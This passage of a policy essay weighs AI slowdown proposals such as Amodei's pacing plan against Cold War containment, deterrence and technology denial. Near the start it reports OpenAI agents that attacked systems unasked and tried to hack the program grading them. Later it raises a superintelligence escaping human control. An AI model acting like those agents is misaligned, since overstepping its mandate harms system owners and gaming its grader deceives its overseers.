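Slowing the rival can give a state more time to be careful than extending its own lead. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that chip controls hold Chinese progress to half the American pace. The United States could then work at half speed for as long as the controls lasted and still keep its seven-month lead. If it could stop China from ever reaching the dangerous level, it would face no deadline from China. This is a good reason for a cautious government to prefer denial to a bigger lead. But American companies also compete with one another, and denying China superintelligence would not by itself make them slow down.

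### Amodei's plan to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slowing the improvement of AI and tried to address both kinds of competition. He gave two reasons for a slowdown. The first was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

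Amodei thought that the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Current models have many of the relevant faults, so researchers could use extra time well. Amodei believes that another year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

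- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

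Bauschard recounts Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. Amodei expects those projects to risk losing control of their AI in ways that American companies avoid. If they kept control anyway, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

Amodei's plan for slowing American AI companies comes with a plan for slowing Chinese ones. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. Amodei predicted that these measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial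 interests* (2026). The aim is to outpace China, but the method is to deny it technology, and the extra lead is supposed to allow American companies to slow down.

A second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), followed at the end of November. It rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because, it argues, authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. It proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how quickly companies can use AI to improve AI. Anthropic has also started to slow itself down. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

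### How much of the lead would caution cost?

The blogger Scott Alexander has estimated that safety rules would reduce the United States' lead very little. That is plausible for testing and reporting rules, which mostly cost money. Waiting periods add delay, which is easier to compare with the average American lead of seven months.

| Measure | Length | Share of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
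| Anthropic's wait before a new model helps to improve the next | 14 days | 7% |
| Anthropic's delay to training its next model | At least six weeks | At least 20% |
| The wait that Amodei proposes for the law | 60 to 90 days | 28% to 42% |

These shares probably overstate how much each wait shrinks the lead, because researchers and older models keep working during it. Anthropic's delays also don't hold back OpenAI or Google. But a waiting period applies to every new model. If a company built three models a year, 90-day waits would add up to about nine months a year, which is more than the lead. Even if only a third of that time were lost progress, the lead would be gone in a little over two years.

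A legal wait that long would therefore be hard to sustain unless China slowed down too, voluntarily or not. China might slow down somewhat anyway, to the extent that it keeps up by copying. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. But Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's idea of good practice is still woefully inadequate, and that its efforts to lead the industry by example encourage others to race.

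### The reactions to Amodei

Critics who favour racing think that any slowdown helps China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, describes two ways to win: reaching superintelligence first, or producing the open-weight models on which everyone else builds. Leavy thinks Amodei's plan would damage American chances of both. Open-weight developers can't easily meet a requirement that they be able to withdraw a model if something goes wrong, because anyone may already have downloaded it. China already leads in open-weight models, and people downloaded its Qwen model three billion times in six months.

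The harm Leavy identifies is real, but it is a loss of influence and market share. Three billion downloads don't bring China correspondingly closer to superintelligence. If the fear is that China will build a dangerous system first, the length of the American lead and how quickly a slowdown would use it up matter more.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unrestrained commercial race is dangerous but asks whether the industry should regulate itself. Anthropic was ahead in that race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. In the November essay, Amodei partly addresses Karpf's concern by calling for legislation, but he is still proposing the terms for regulating his own company.

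The Chinese government objected to the other half of the plan. Stan reports that its commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the Global Times that Amodei contradicts himself by accepting that a global slowdown needs China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

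Governments often put pressure on a country they hope to bargain with, but the two aims interfere with each other. In the trust dilemma, chip controls make racing alone more attractive to the United States by improving its chances of winning. Chinese leaders can see this, so they have less reason to believe that the United States would hold back if they did. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent. A lead long enough to let American companies be careful could therefore convince China that it had to act before it was too late.

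## What did containment and deterrence mean in the Cold War?

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its leaders assumed that the Soviet Union would eventually build its own. Containment and deterrence, the two Cold War doctrines that writers on AI borrow most often, developed in those years and the two decades after, and neither was a way of keeping the bomb from the Soviet Union.

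### Kennan's containment

On 22 February 1946 Kennan, a diplomat at the American embassy in Moscow, sent Washington the cable known as *George Kennan's 'Long Telegram'*. He argued that Soviet leaders needed a hostile outside world to justify their dictatorship, so concessions would not win them over. But he thought they avoided unnecessary risks and usually withdrew when they met strong resistance, so an opponent with enough force and a clear readiness to use it would seldom have to. He also thought that the Soviet Union was much weaker than the West as a whole, and that nobody yet knew whether its system could survive repeated changes of leader. He believed that the United States could solve the problem without a general war, and that the greatest danger was that Americans would become like their opponents.

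The following year he turned this diagnosis into a policy. In *The Sources of Soviet Conduct* (1947), which *Foreign Affairs* printed under the pseudonym "X", Kennan called for "long-term, patient but firm and vigilant containment of Russian expansive tendencies". The West would meet Soviet pressure with counter-force wherever it appeared. Soviet leaders had no timetable and believed history was on their side, so they would accept each setback, especially if the West left them a way to back down without humiliation. Meanwhile their problems at home would grow. The population was exhausted, the economy was lopsided, and sooner or later there would be a struggle to succeed Stalin. Kennan expected Soviet power eventually to break up or mellow, and asked readers to suppose that the West could contain it for ten to fifteen years. The Soviet Union broke up 44 years after the article appeared.

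Neither text mentions atomic weapons. Under Kennan's policy, a Soviet bomb would have mattered only if it had helped Moscow to expand.

Wright, in *Mr. "X" and Containment*, counts the article among the most controversial documents of the Cold War. According to P. M. Carpenter's introduction to *Excerpt from "American Diplomacy"* (Kennan, 1947), Kennan meant political containment, such as the Marshall Plan's economic aid to Europe, and was dismayed that readers took the article as a call for military containment. He later admitted that his writing was "at best ambiguous", which seems fair given that the article used phrases like "counter-force".

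### NSC-68 and the military build-up

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and in January 1950 President Truman ordered a review of American strategy. Paul Nitze, who had succeeded Kennan as head of policy planning at the State Department, led the review. His team finished its report in April, and Drew (1994) reprints it in *NSC-68*.

Nitze's team defined containment as using "all means short of war" to block Soviet expansion, expose Soviet propaganda, make Moscow give up some of the control it already had, and encourage the Soviet system's decay. They thought that containment without superior military strength was "no more than a policy of bluff".

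The team also gave containment a deadline, which Kennan's version lacked. American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would have 10 to 20 bombs in mid-1950 and 200 by mid-1954. If half of the 200 reached American targets, they would seriously damage the country. The team wanted a rapid build-up to delay the date at which Moscow might find a surprise attack tempting, so that containment would have time to work.

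Before the review, the defence secretary was committed to a defence budget of no more than $13.5 billion. Truman at first sent the report back for cost estimates. The Korean War began in June, and by the end of the year he had endorsed a budget of $48.2 billion.

Even this version of containment tolerated a Soviet bomb. Nitze's team thought the United States would be better off in the long run if no country had atomic weapons in peacetime, but they saw no way to achieve this until Soviet policy changed drastically.

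### Four years with a monopoly

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American science during the Second World War, warned in September 1944 that the American and British lead in atomic weapons would last three or four years at most. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme, they thought that only international agreements against secret research and surprise attacks could bring security. Most later forecasts gave the United States longer, and the first Soviet test surprised Washington. It came 49 months after the first American test, close to what Bush and Conant had predicted.

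Their thinking influenced a report of March 1946, mainly the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. According to the encyclopedia entry *Baruch Plan*, the report proposed an international authority that would be the sole owner of atomic technology and promote its peaceful use, but did not propose outlawing nuclear weapons. On 14 June, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan based on the report. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he told delegates that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead".

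The authority would control atomic production and research everywhere, with continuous international inspection. It would decide by majority vote and would not answer to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. According to Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), the United States could count on that majority. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, rejected the plan on 24 July.

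Looking back in 1950, Nitze's team saw that under such a plan the United States would give up far more bombs and factories than the Soviet Union. But the Soviet Union would have to open its entire territory to foreign inspectors, which was incompatible with its system as it stood. Washington wouldn't have accepted less intrusive terms, because American experts had concluded that inspection could not guarantee control without international ownership from the mine onwards.

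Better terms probably would not have satisfied Stalin either. The documents in Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb.

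Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could retaliate with atomic weapons. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) shows that the idea reached the White House. In December 1947 an official board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini concluded that offensive measures were the only generally effective defence against atomic weapons, and wanted the United States to redefine aggression accordingly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent Truman the report with the relevant paragraphs marked, and noted that the decision was political and his to make. According to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill were among those who expressed the logic of preventive war while only the United States had atomic weapons.

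Two of the boldest public calls for preventive war came after the American nuclear monopoly had ended. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said the United States should be willing to start "a war to compel cooperation for peace". General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview that year, and the head of the air force removed him from his post.

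Truman refused to consider preventive war. "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace", he wrote in his memoirs. Nitze's team also ruled out an ultimatum, recording that the United States was not prepared to use its atomic superiority to force the Soviet Union into agreements.

Moral scruples were only part of the reason the United States did not attack the Soviet Union. A military study of May 1949 found that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry, but might unite the population behind its government. Soviet troops could meanwhile have overrun most of Western Europe. The United States still had far more bombs than the Soviet Union after 1949, but in a 1988 study the historian Marc Trachtenberg called this superiority a "wasting asset", an advantage that would shrink over time.

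Advocates of racing can use this history to argue that it was better to be first than second, since Nitze's team believed that American atomic superiority was restraining Soviet aggression. They can also argue that the atomic monopoly failed to bring dominance because early bombs were too few and too weak, and that superintelligence would be different. That distinction is reasonable, but it makes their case depend on superintelligence being decisive, which Fearon disputes.

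The history better supports those, like Adler, who doubt that finishing first is enough. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for 49 months, yet it could not get inspectors into the Soviet Union or persuade Stalin to stop his bomb program. By the earlier arithmetic for leads, a seven-month lead in AI would match that one only if research ran seven times as fast as before. Even then, Americans would have only seven months to build whatever weapons were supposed to make the lead useful.

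Supporters of mutual containment can cite a warning from Nitze's team that an agreement gives less security the later it comes, because the rival has more material to hide. But the Baruch Plan failed even though it came before the Soviet Union had any bombs to give up. People willing to live with a rival's superintelligence can note that the United States lived with the Soviet bomb. But this is only one case, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 could have ended in nuclear war.

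### How nuclear deterrence came to work

Gentile finds that America's first atomic war plans were meant to win a war by destroying Soviet industry, and that planners regarded any deterrent effect as a bonus. After the Soviet Union also acquired atomic weapons, Nitze's team feared that two large arsenals might act "not as a deterrent, but as an incitement to war".

Suppose two rivals each have 200 bombs, and half of the bombs they launch reach their targets. A country that lets its enemy go first can expect 100 bombs to hit it. But if each side's bombers sit unprotected at a few airfields, where a surprise attack would destroy 95% of them, a country that attacks first can expect only five bombs in return. Both governments know this, so in a crisis each has a strong reason to attack before the other does.

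Submarines and hardened missile silos made striking first less useful by protecting bombs from a surprise attack. If such an attack could destroy only 20% of the enemy's bombs, it would reduce the expected number of hits from 100 to 80. Either number would be ruinous, so each side would have much less reason to rush to attack. Strategists call the ability to survive an attack and still retaliate a second-strike capability. Once both sides have it, neither can protect itself by attacking, and both are cautious because they remain vulnerable.

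The United States and the Soviet Union had the technical means for this by about the mid-1960s, some fifteen years after the first Soviet test. Njolstad (1994), in *In Search of Superiority*, dates the American strategy of "assured destruction" to 1964–73, after earlier periods of planning for an "atomic blitz" and "massive retaliation". But he describes American policy throughout the Cold War as a search for superiority. American governments kept trying to escape mutual vulnerability, even while it was helping to protect them.

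The political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by denial from deterrence by punishment in 1961. In Europe, Western troops able to stop a Soviet invasion provided deterrence by denial, while the threat to bomb Soviet cities was deterrence by punishment. An attacker's expected gain can be written as *pG* − *C* − *rH*, where *p* is the chance of winning the prize, *G* is its value, *C* is the attacker's ordinary losses from fighting, *r* is the chance that the defender carries out its threat, and *H* is the harm threatened. Deterrence by denial lowers *p*, while deterrence by punishment relies on *r* and *H*.

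Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of winning a prize worth 10 and loses 2 by fighting, whatever the outcome. Without any threat of punishment, the attacker expects to gain 4. Strong defences that cut the chance of success to 10% would turn this into an expected loss of 1. With the chance of success still at 60%, a threatened punishment of 20 would lead to an expected loss of 6 if the attacker saw a 50% chance of suffering it. But if the attacker thought the chance of punishment was only 10%, it would still expect to gain 2.

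In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) credits Henry Kissinger with recognizing in 1957 that threatening nuclear war over everything lacked credibility because it carried such a risk of Armageddon. Nitze's team had already complained that the United States could answer a local Soviet attack only by giving way or by starting a world war. In the early 1960s Washington moved to "flexible response", which gave it more options, and later negotiated limits on weapons. Ferguson thinks AI has reached a stage comparable to the late 1950s, and wants the two powers to move quickly to a détente based on AI arms control.

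### How superintelligence differs

Cold War deterrence was meant to stop the other side from using its bombs. Proposals such as MAIM would instead deter a state from building superintelligence, which is a harder task. Six differences between nuclear weapons and superintelligence affect how well the Cold War doctrines apply.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, observe that outsiders can watch nuclear infrastructure. A data centre may look the same whether it is training a dangerous system or serving customers. This weakens the parallel with deterrence, because a state can't punish a rival for crossing a line unless it notices the crossing. It does little to weaken the parallel with containment, which Kennan designed for a country so secretive that he doubted whether even Stalin had an accurate picture of the world. To contain Moscow, the West needed to see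 where it was trying to expand, but didn't need to see inside its laboratories. Nuclear programmes were also hard to observe at first. The American estimate of the Soviet stockpile for mid-1952 ranged from 45 to 90 bombs.

Fast AI progress weakens both Cold War parallels, especially containment. Kennan could wait for the Soviet system to change, but a country with a seven-month lead can't expect its rival's politics to change before the rival catches up. Deterrence took fifteen years to become stable after 1949, and it would have less time here. Sarah Kreps argues that a long, ambiguous approach to AGI would be the most dangerous because states would misjudge one another, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Brundage replies that speed leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument also depends on transparency, but racing states have strong reasons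 to keep secrets.

**Retaliation.** If Fearon is right that nuclear forces would survive, both parallels hold up fairly well here. Each side could still deter an all-out attack, and a country that was behind in AI could still resist pressure. But Mueller warns that leaders' beliefs may matter more than the facts. A government that wrongly thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear forces would have the same reason to strike first that worried Nitze's team in 1950.

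**Independent action.** Unlike a bomb, a superintelligence might have aims of its own. Ferguson quotes the historian Matthew Lowenstein, who compares people to horses, which flourished while humans needed them and declined once machines took over their work. Deterrence relies on leaders who can weigh a threat and hold back, so it offers little protection against a system that no leader controls. Containment wouldn't help much either, since there is no reason to expect such a system to mellow. If people lose control, this difference weakens both parallels more than any other.

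**Civilian use.** Kennan wrote in 1946 that Americans had no investments to guard in Russia and no real trade to lose. The United States and China have a great deal of both, so restricting trade in AI costs more than restricting strategic goods did under CoCom, the committee of Western governments that kept such goods from the Soviet bloc. This weakens the parallel with containment. Vaynman and Volpe add that civilian and military AI are so closely integrated that inspecting one would expose secrets about the other. Deterring a country from building AI that its hospitals and banks use is also harder than deterring it from building a bomb, although deterring an attack is no harder than before.

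Governments controlled nuclear weapons from the start, but private companies are developing advanced AI. Ferguson describes one AI race between two superpowers and another among about five companies, which the American government has chosen not to regulate beyond a voluntary review of new models. Private ownership mainly weakens the parallel with deterrence, because a threat to Washington works only if Washington can make the companies stop. It matters less for containment, since Kennan counted on a healthy capitalist economy to prove Communist predictions wrong. Washington could take control of the companies, but Beijing might see that as the start of the national project it feared.

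## Has denying a rival a decisive technology worked before?

American governments came to accept the Soviet bomb, but throughout the Cold War they tried to keep advanced electronics and machine tools from the Soviet Union, and nuclear weapons from almost every other country. They slowed many programmes and ended some. They had the least success against large countries determined to catch up, the kind of rival most people have in mind when they talk about denying superintelligence.

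### CoCom and the Soviet bloc

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, operated from January 1950 until 1994. Its members eventually included Japan, Australia and most of NATO. They never signed a treaty, and probably never wrote their agreement down. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, described how the committee worked.

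The members kept separate lists for munitions, nuclear materials and industrial goods. They seldom argued about the first two, but the industrial list caused trouble because it covered civilian goods with military uses, such as computers and jet engines. Members agreed not to sell the most sensitive of these to Communist countries. They could sell some others up to a quota, and the rest if they monitored how the buyer used them and reported to the committee.

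A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item needed an exception, and any member could veto it. In 1977 the committee had 1,087 requests before it, of which it approved 836 and refused 31. The United States objected to 30 of the 31 it refused. The low number of refusals may understate the embargo's effect, because companies probably didn't apply for sales they expected Washington to block. American companies were the biggest users of exceptions, largely because they led the world in computers.

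The length of the industrial embargo list changed with politics. It grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and shrank to 118 by July 1958. The political scientist Michael Mastanduno, in *Economic Containment* (1992), distinguishes economic warfare, which aims to weaken an enemy's whole economy, from a strategic embargo, which withholds only what would directly help its armed forces. CoCom began with something close to economic warfare and settled into a strategic embargo because the Europeans would not give up so much trade for long.

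At first Washington could use aid to press its allies to go along with the embargo. In 1949 it gave Western Europe $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe came to only $1.8 billion. By 1955 the aid had fallen to $2 billion and the trade had grown to nearly $2.5 billion. The embargo lasted almost forty years after this leverage faded, mainly because the allies agreed that the Soviet Union was dangerous. Even French officials, who complained the most, told the Office of Technology Assessment that the committee coordinating the embargo was useful.

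It also caused constant friction. Each side suspected the other of using security as an excuse to take business from its companies, and American reviewers regularly missed the committee's deadlines. *Cocom Feuds Over Trade to East Bloc*, a press report from 1984, noted that Washington controlled a third more items than the committee did, and that West European companies avoided buying American know-how because of the paperwork. The United States therefore lost some sales in allied countries as well as in the Eastern bloc.

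Some embargoed goods got through anyway. Switzerland and Sweden made some of these products but never joined the embargo. A French company sold semiconductor technology to Poland, and the technology probably helped Soviet manufacturers too. In the most notorious breach, which began in 1982, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly supplied the Soviet Union with eight machine tools that could carve submarine propellers very precisely. Smoother propellers make less noise, which would make the submarines harder for the US Navy to track. When the sale was discovered, police arrested executives and American military stores stopped selling Toshiba products. It is unclear how much damage the sale did, because Soviet submarines had started to get quieter before the machines arrived.

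The Soviet bloc fell behind in computing during the embargo. Its main family of mainframes, which appeared in the early 1970s, copied a design that IBM had announced in 1964. But central planning also gave Soviet factories little reason to innovate, and nobody can say with much confidence how much of that lag of roughly eight years was due to CoCom. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* argues that the controls worked partly because the Soviet economy was already isolated. Mastanduno's book is chiefly about how Washington won its allies' cooperation, which is much easier to document than the embargo's effect on Soviet power.

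The CoCom embargo seems to have been better at keeping the Soviet Union behind the West than at keeping it below a given level of capability. Under it, Soviet engineers built a hydrogen bomb, launched the first satellite and, by about 1970, roughly matched the United States in long-range nuclear missiles. But they were still well behind in electronics when the Soviet Union collapsed.

### Keeping the bomb from other countries

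Nuclear non-proliferation is the most ambitious attempt at denial so far. The historian Francis Gavin argues in *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015) that American governments pursued it as a goal separate from containing the Soviet Union. They used treaties, export controls, sanctions, promises of protection and sometimes threats of force to keep allies as well as enemies from getting nuclear weapons.

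The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them. The other members promised not to acquire any, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology, and agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their facilities. India never joined, and in 1974 it tested a bomb made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main nuclear exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common export restrictions.

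In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today. Scholars disagree about how much denial contributed, since many countries never wanted the bomb or decided it wasn't worth building. The clearest successes are South Korea and Taiwan, which both started weapons programmes and dropped them under American pressure. Both relied on the United States for their defence, so Washington could threaten to withdraw protection they needed more than a bomb. It had no such leverage over North Korea. Pakistan got around suppliers' restrictions by stealing centrifuge designs from the Netherlands and buying parts from many companies.

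The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty never stopped a great power from building the bomb, and wasn't meant to. Some people still see it as a model for AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, the writer Sebastian Mallaby suggests that the United States and China could jointly supply AI to other countries on condition that nobody releases dangerous open-weight models. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, points out that China did not join the nuclear treaty until 1992. A bargain like Mallaby's might keep dangerous AI from third countries, but it would not settle how far the United States and China could develop their own.

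### The plan to attack China's programme

Both China's ally, the Soviet Union, and its enemy, the United States, tried to keep it from getting nuclear weapons before its first test. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs both attempts from declassified documents. The Soviet Union had promised China a sample atomic bomb and was helping it plan a plutonium plant. Moscow began to back out of the deal in June 1959, before it had delivered the bomb or any of the plant's key components. China carried on alone and tested a bomb in October 1964, a little over five years later.

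Kennedy dreaded that test. According to an official who heard him, he wondered aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese facilities. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to coerce Beijing, from sabotage and blockade to air raids and a tactical nuclear weapon. They thought open force was unrealistic unless Moscow at least approved, because China might retaliate and the war might spread. In July Kennedy sent an envoy to ask Khrushchev, who wasn't interested and said that nuclear weapons would make China more restrained.

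The administration then considered acting without the Soviets. Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid when he visited Washington in September. Kennedy asked him whether 300 to 500 men could really fly as far as the nuclear complex at Baotou without being shot down. By December the Joint Chiefs had a plan for conventional bombing, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack instead.

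The most careful analysis came from Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department. In 1963 he argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia. American forces could reach China but Chinese forces could not reach the United States, so Beijing was very unlikely to use nuclear weapons first. In April 1964 he considered an attack on China's nuclear programme. It might discourage India and Japan from building bombs, but it would delay China by perhaps only four or five years. China would then probably rebuild underground, behind stronger air defences, and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Washington also might not know about all the targets.

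On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson accepted his advisers' view that it was better to let China test a nuclear bomb than to attack without provocation. He was also running for re-election as the candidate of peace. He left open joint action with Moscow, but the Soviet ambassador dismissed the idea ten days later. China exploded its bomb on 16 October.

Robert Johnson was right to worry about the intelligence. American analysts thought the first Chinese bomb would use plutonium from a reactor at Baotou. There was no such reactor, and the bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou. Johnson himself, relying on bad intelligence, had described that plant as "incomplete and possibly incompleteable" when it was already producing what China needed. A raid on Baotou alone would have missed the source of the bomb's uranium. The day before the test, CIA scientists said it could come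 at any time but predicted it would come within the next six to eight months.

China was also building a plutonium reactor elsewhere, and a second route to a bomb makes a programme harder to stop. An attacker with an independent 80% chance of blocking each of two routes has only a 64% chance of blocking both.

Burr and Richelson judge that an attack would have done far more harm than good, and China turned out to be a cautious nuclear power. But restraint also had drawbacks. George Rathjens, an arms control official, complained in December 1964 that Robert Johnson had given too little weight to a Chinese bomb's effect on other countries, and India tested a bomb ten years later. Washington held back partly because enough people had decided that a Chinese bomb would be tolerable. Anyone who believes that a rival's superintelligence would be decisive can't rely on that reason for restraint.

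### Bombing and sabotage in Iraq and Iran

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had sold to Iraq. For years the raid was the standard example of preventive action that worked, since Iraq still had no nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources to challenge that view. Before the raid Iraq had no real weapons programme. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* summarises her evidence that nuclear work there was drifting and that the reactor was poorly suited to making a bomb. After the raid Saddam Hussein started a secret programme. Without the reactor, his scientists had to take a slower and more difficult route and wasted a great deal of effort, but Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb by 1991, when the Gulf War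 stopped the programme.

The dispute is about what Iraq would have done without the raid. The raid delayed Saddam if he would eventually have wanted a bomb anyway, but gave him a reason to hurry if he had no firm plan to build one. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence makes the second account more persuasive, though no document can show what he would have decided had the reactor survived. On either account, the raid alone did not keep Iraq from the bomb, since it took a much larger war ten years later to end the programme.

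Her policy brief for *International Security*, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, counts only three targeted attacks of this kind: on a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway in 1942–43, on Osirak, and on a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007. She suggests that the effect depends on how advanced the target's nuclear program is. A country that has barely started may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, while one that can already make its own nuclear fuel can rebuild faster and has more reason to want a deterrent against the next attack. She acknowledges that this is a hypothesis drawn from very few cases.

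Counting more cases creates a different problem, because many of the attacks in Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* were on programmes that were officially peaceful and under IAEA inspection. If a country wasn't building a bomb, its lack of one ten years after an attack is poor evidence that the attack worked.

Sabotage is cheaper than bombing and easier to deny. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, broke centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant in 2009 and 2010 by changing how fast they spun. It probably destroyed about 1,000 of some 9,000 machines. Officials in the Obama administration estimated that it delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years, but Iran replaced the centrifuges within months, and some analysts doubt that it lost much time. The worm also spread to computers around the world, where anyone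 could study it.

Iran was the kind of advanced target that Braut-Hegghammer had warned about. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites for twelve days. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working at the time. In late October 2026 IAEA head Rafael Grossi said there was no evidence that Iran had repaired the damaged sites, according to *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (Free Press Journal, 2026). The known plants therefore seem to have stayed out of action for at least 16 months, a delay close to the 18 months at the lower end of the official estimate for Stuxnet.

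But nobody outside Iran knows where its most dangerous material is. Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade and enough for up to ten bombs. The IAEA is supposed to check such material every month but has not seen it since June 2025. Inspectors had also arranged to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June, the day the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still doesn't know exactly where that plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

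The United States and Israel did not consider the 2025 campaign sufficient either. On 28 February 2026 they struck again, this time mainly at command posts, air defences, missile sites and airfields, and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Mallaby mentions that the war affected food and energy prices and American monetary policy. In November Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while President Trump was threatening further attacks, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran may have other reasons to keep inspectors out, but the threats give it a good excuse. The United States has since offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme.

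Bombing has made Iran's nuclear programme harder to see, as predicted. The other prediction, that it would speed up an Iranian bomb, hasn't come true so far, at least not visibly. Losing sight of a rival's programme is a serious problem for a state that wants to keep the rival below a threshold, because it may find out too late that the rival has crossed it.

### Offsetting instead of denying

The United States also dealt with Soviet strength by accepting it and building something better, which the Pentagon came to call an "offset". In the 1950s the Eisenhower administration relied on nuclear weapons to make up for the much larger Soviet army in Europe. This was cheaper than matching the Soviets soldier for soldier, but the strategy became less credible as the Soviet nuclear arsenal grew, and by about 1970 the advantage was gone.

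In the late 1970s the defence secretary, Harold Brown, and his head of research, William Perry, tried again. The Soviet bloc had roughly three times as many tanks as the West. Brown and Perry put money into precision-guided weapons, better sensors and stealth aircraft, which radar can hardly see, rather than into more tanks. By 1984 the Soviet chief of staff, Nikolai Ogarkov, was warning that such weapons could be nearly as destructive as nuclear ones. American forces used them very effectively against Iraq in 1991. The lead lasted for a generation. By 2014 China and Russia had precision weapons of their own, and the Pentagon announced a third offset, based partly on AI and autonomous machines.

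These efforts were expensive, but they required no war and no vetoes over what allies could sell. They also show that outpacing and denial can help each other. The second offset's weapons depended on microelectronics, the field where the Soviet Union was weakest and where CoCom tried hardest to keep it weak. That is probably the best argument that the embargo was worthwhile.

An offset protects a country against being outmatched, but the Soviet Union could still launch thousands of nuclear warheads, and the United States needed deterrence against those. A rival's AI would pose the same problem if it were dangerous even when it was second best.

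### The conditions for success

Four conditions seem to have helped denial succeed: few suppliers, a target that was weak or dependent, suppliers who stuck together, and a technology that took a long time to build from scratch. The table gives a rough judgement of how far each condition held in five cases.

| Case | Few suppliers? | Weak or dependent target? | Suppliers united? | Long to build from scratch? | Outcome |
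|---|---|---|---|---|---|
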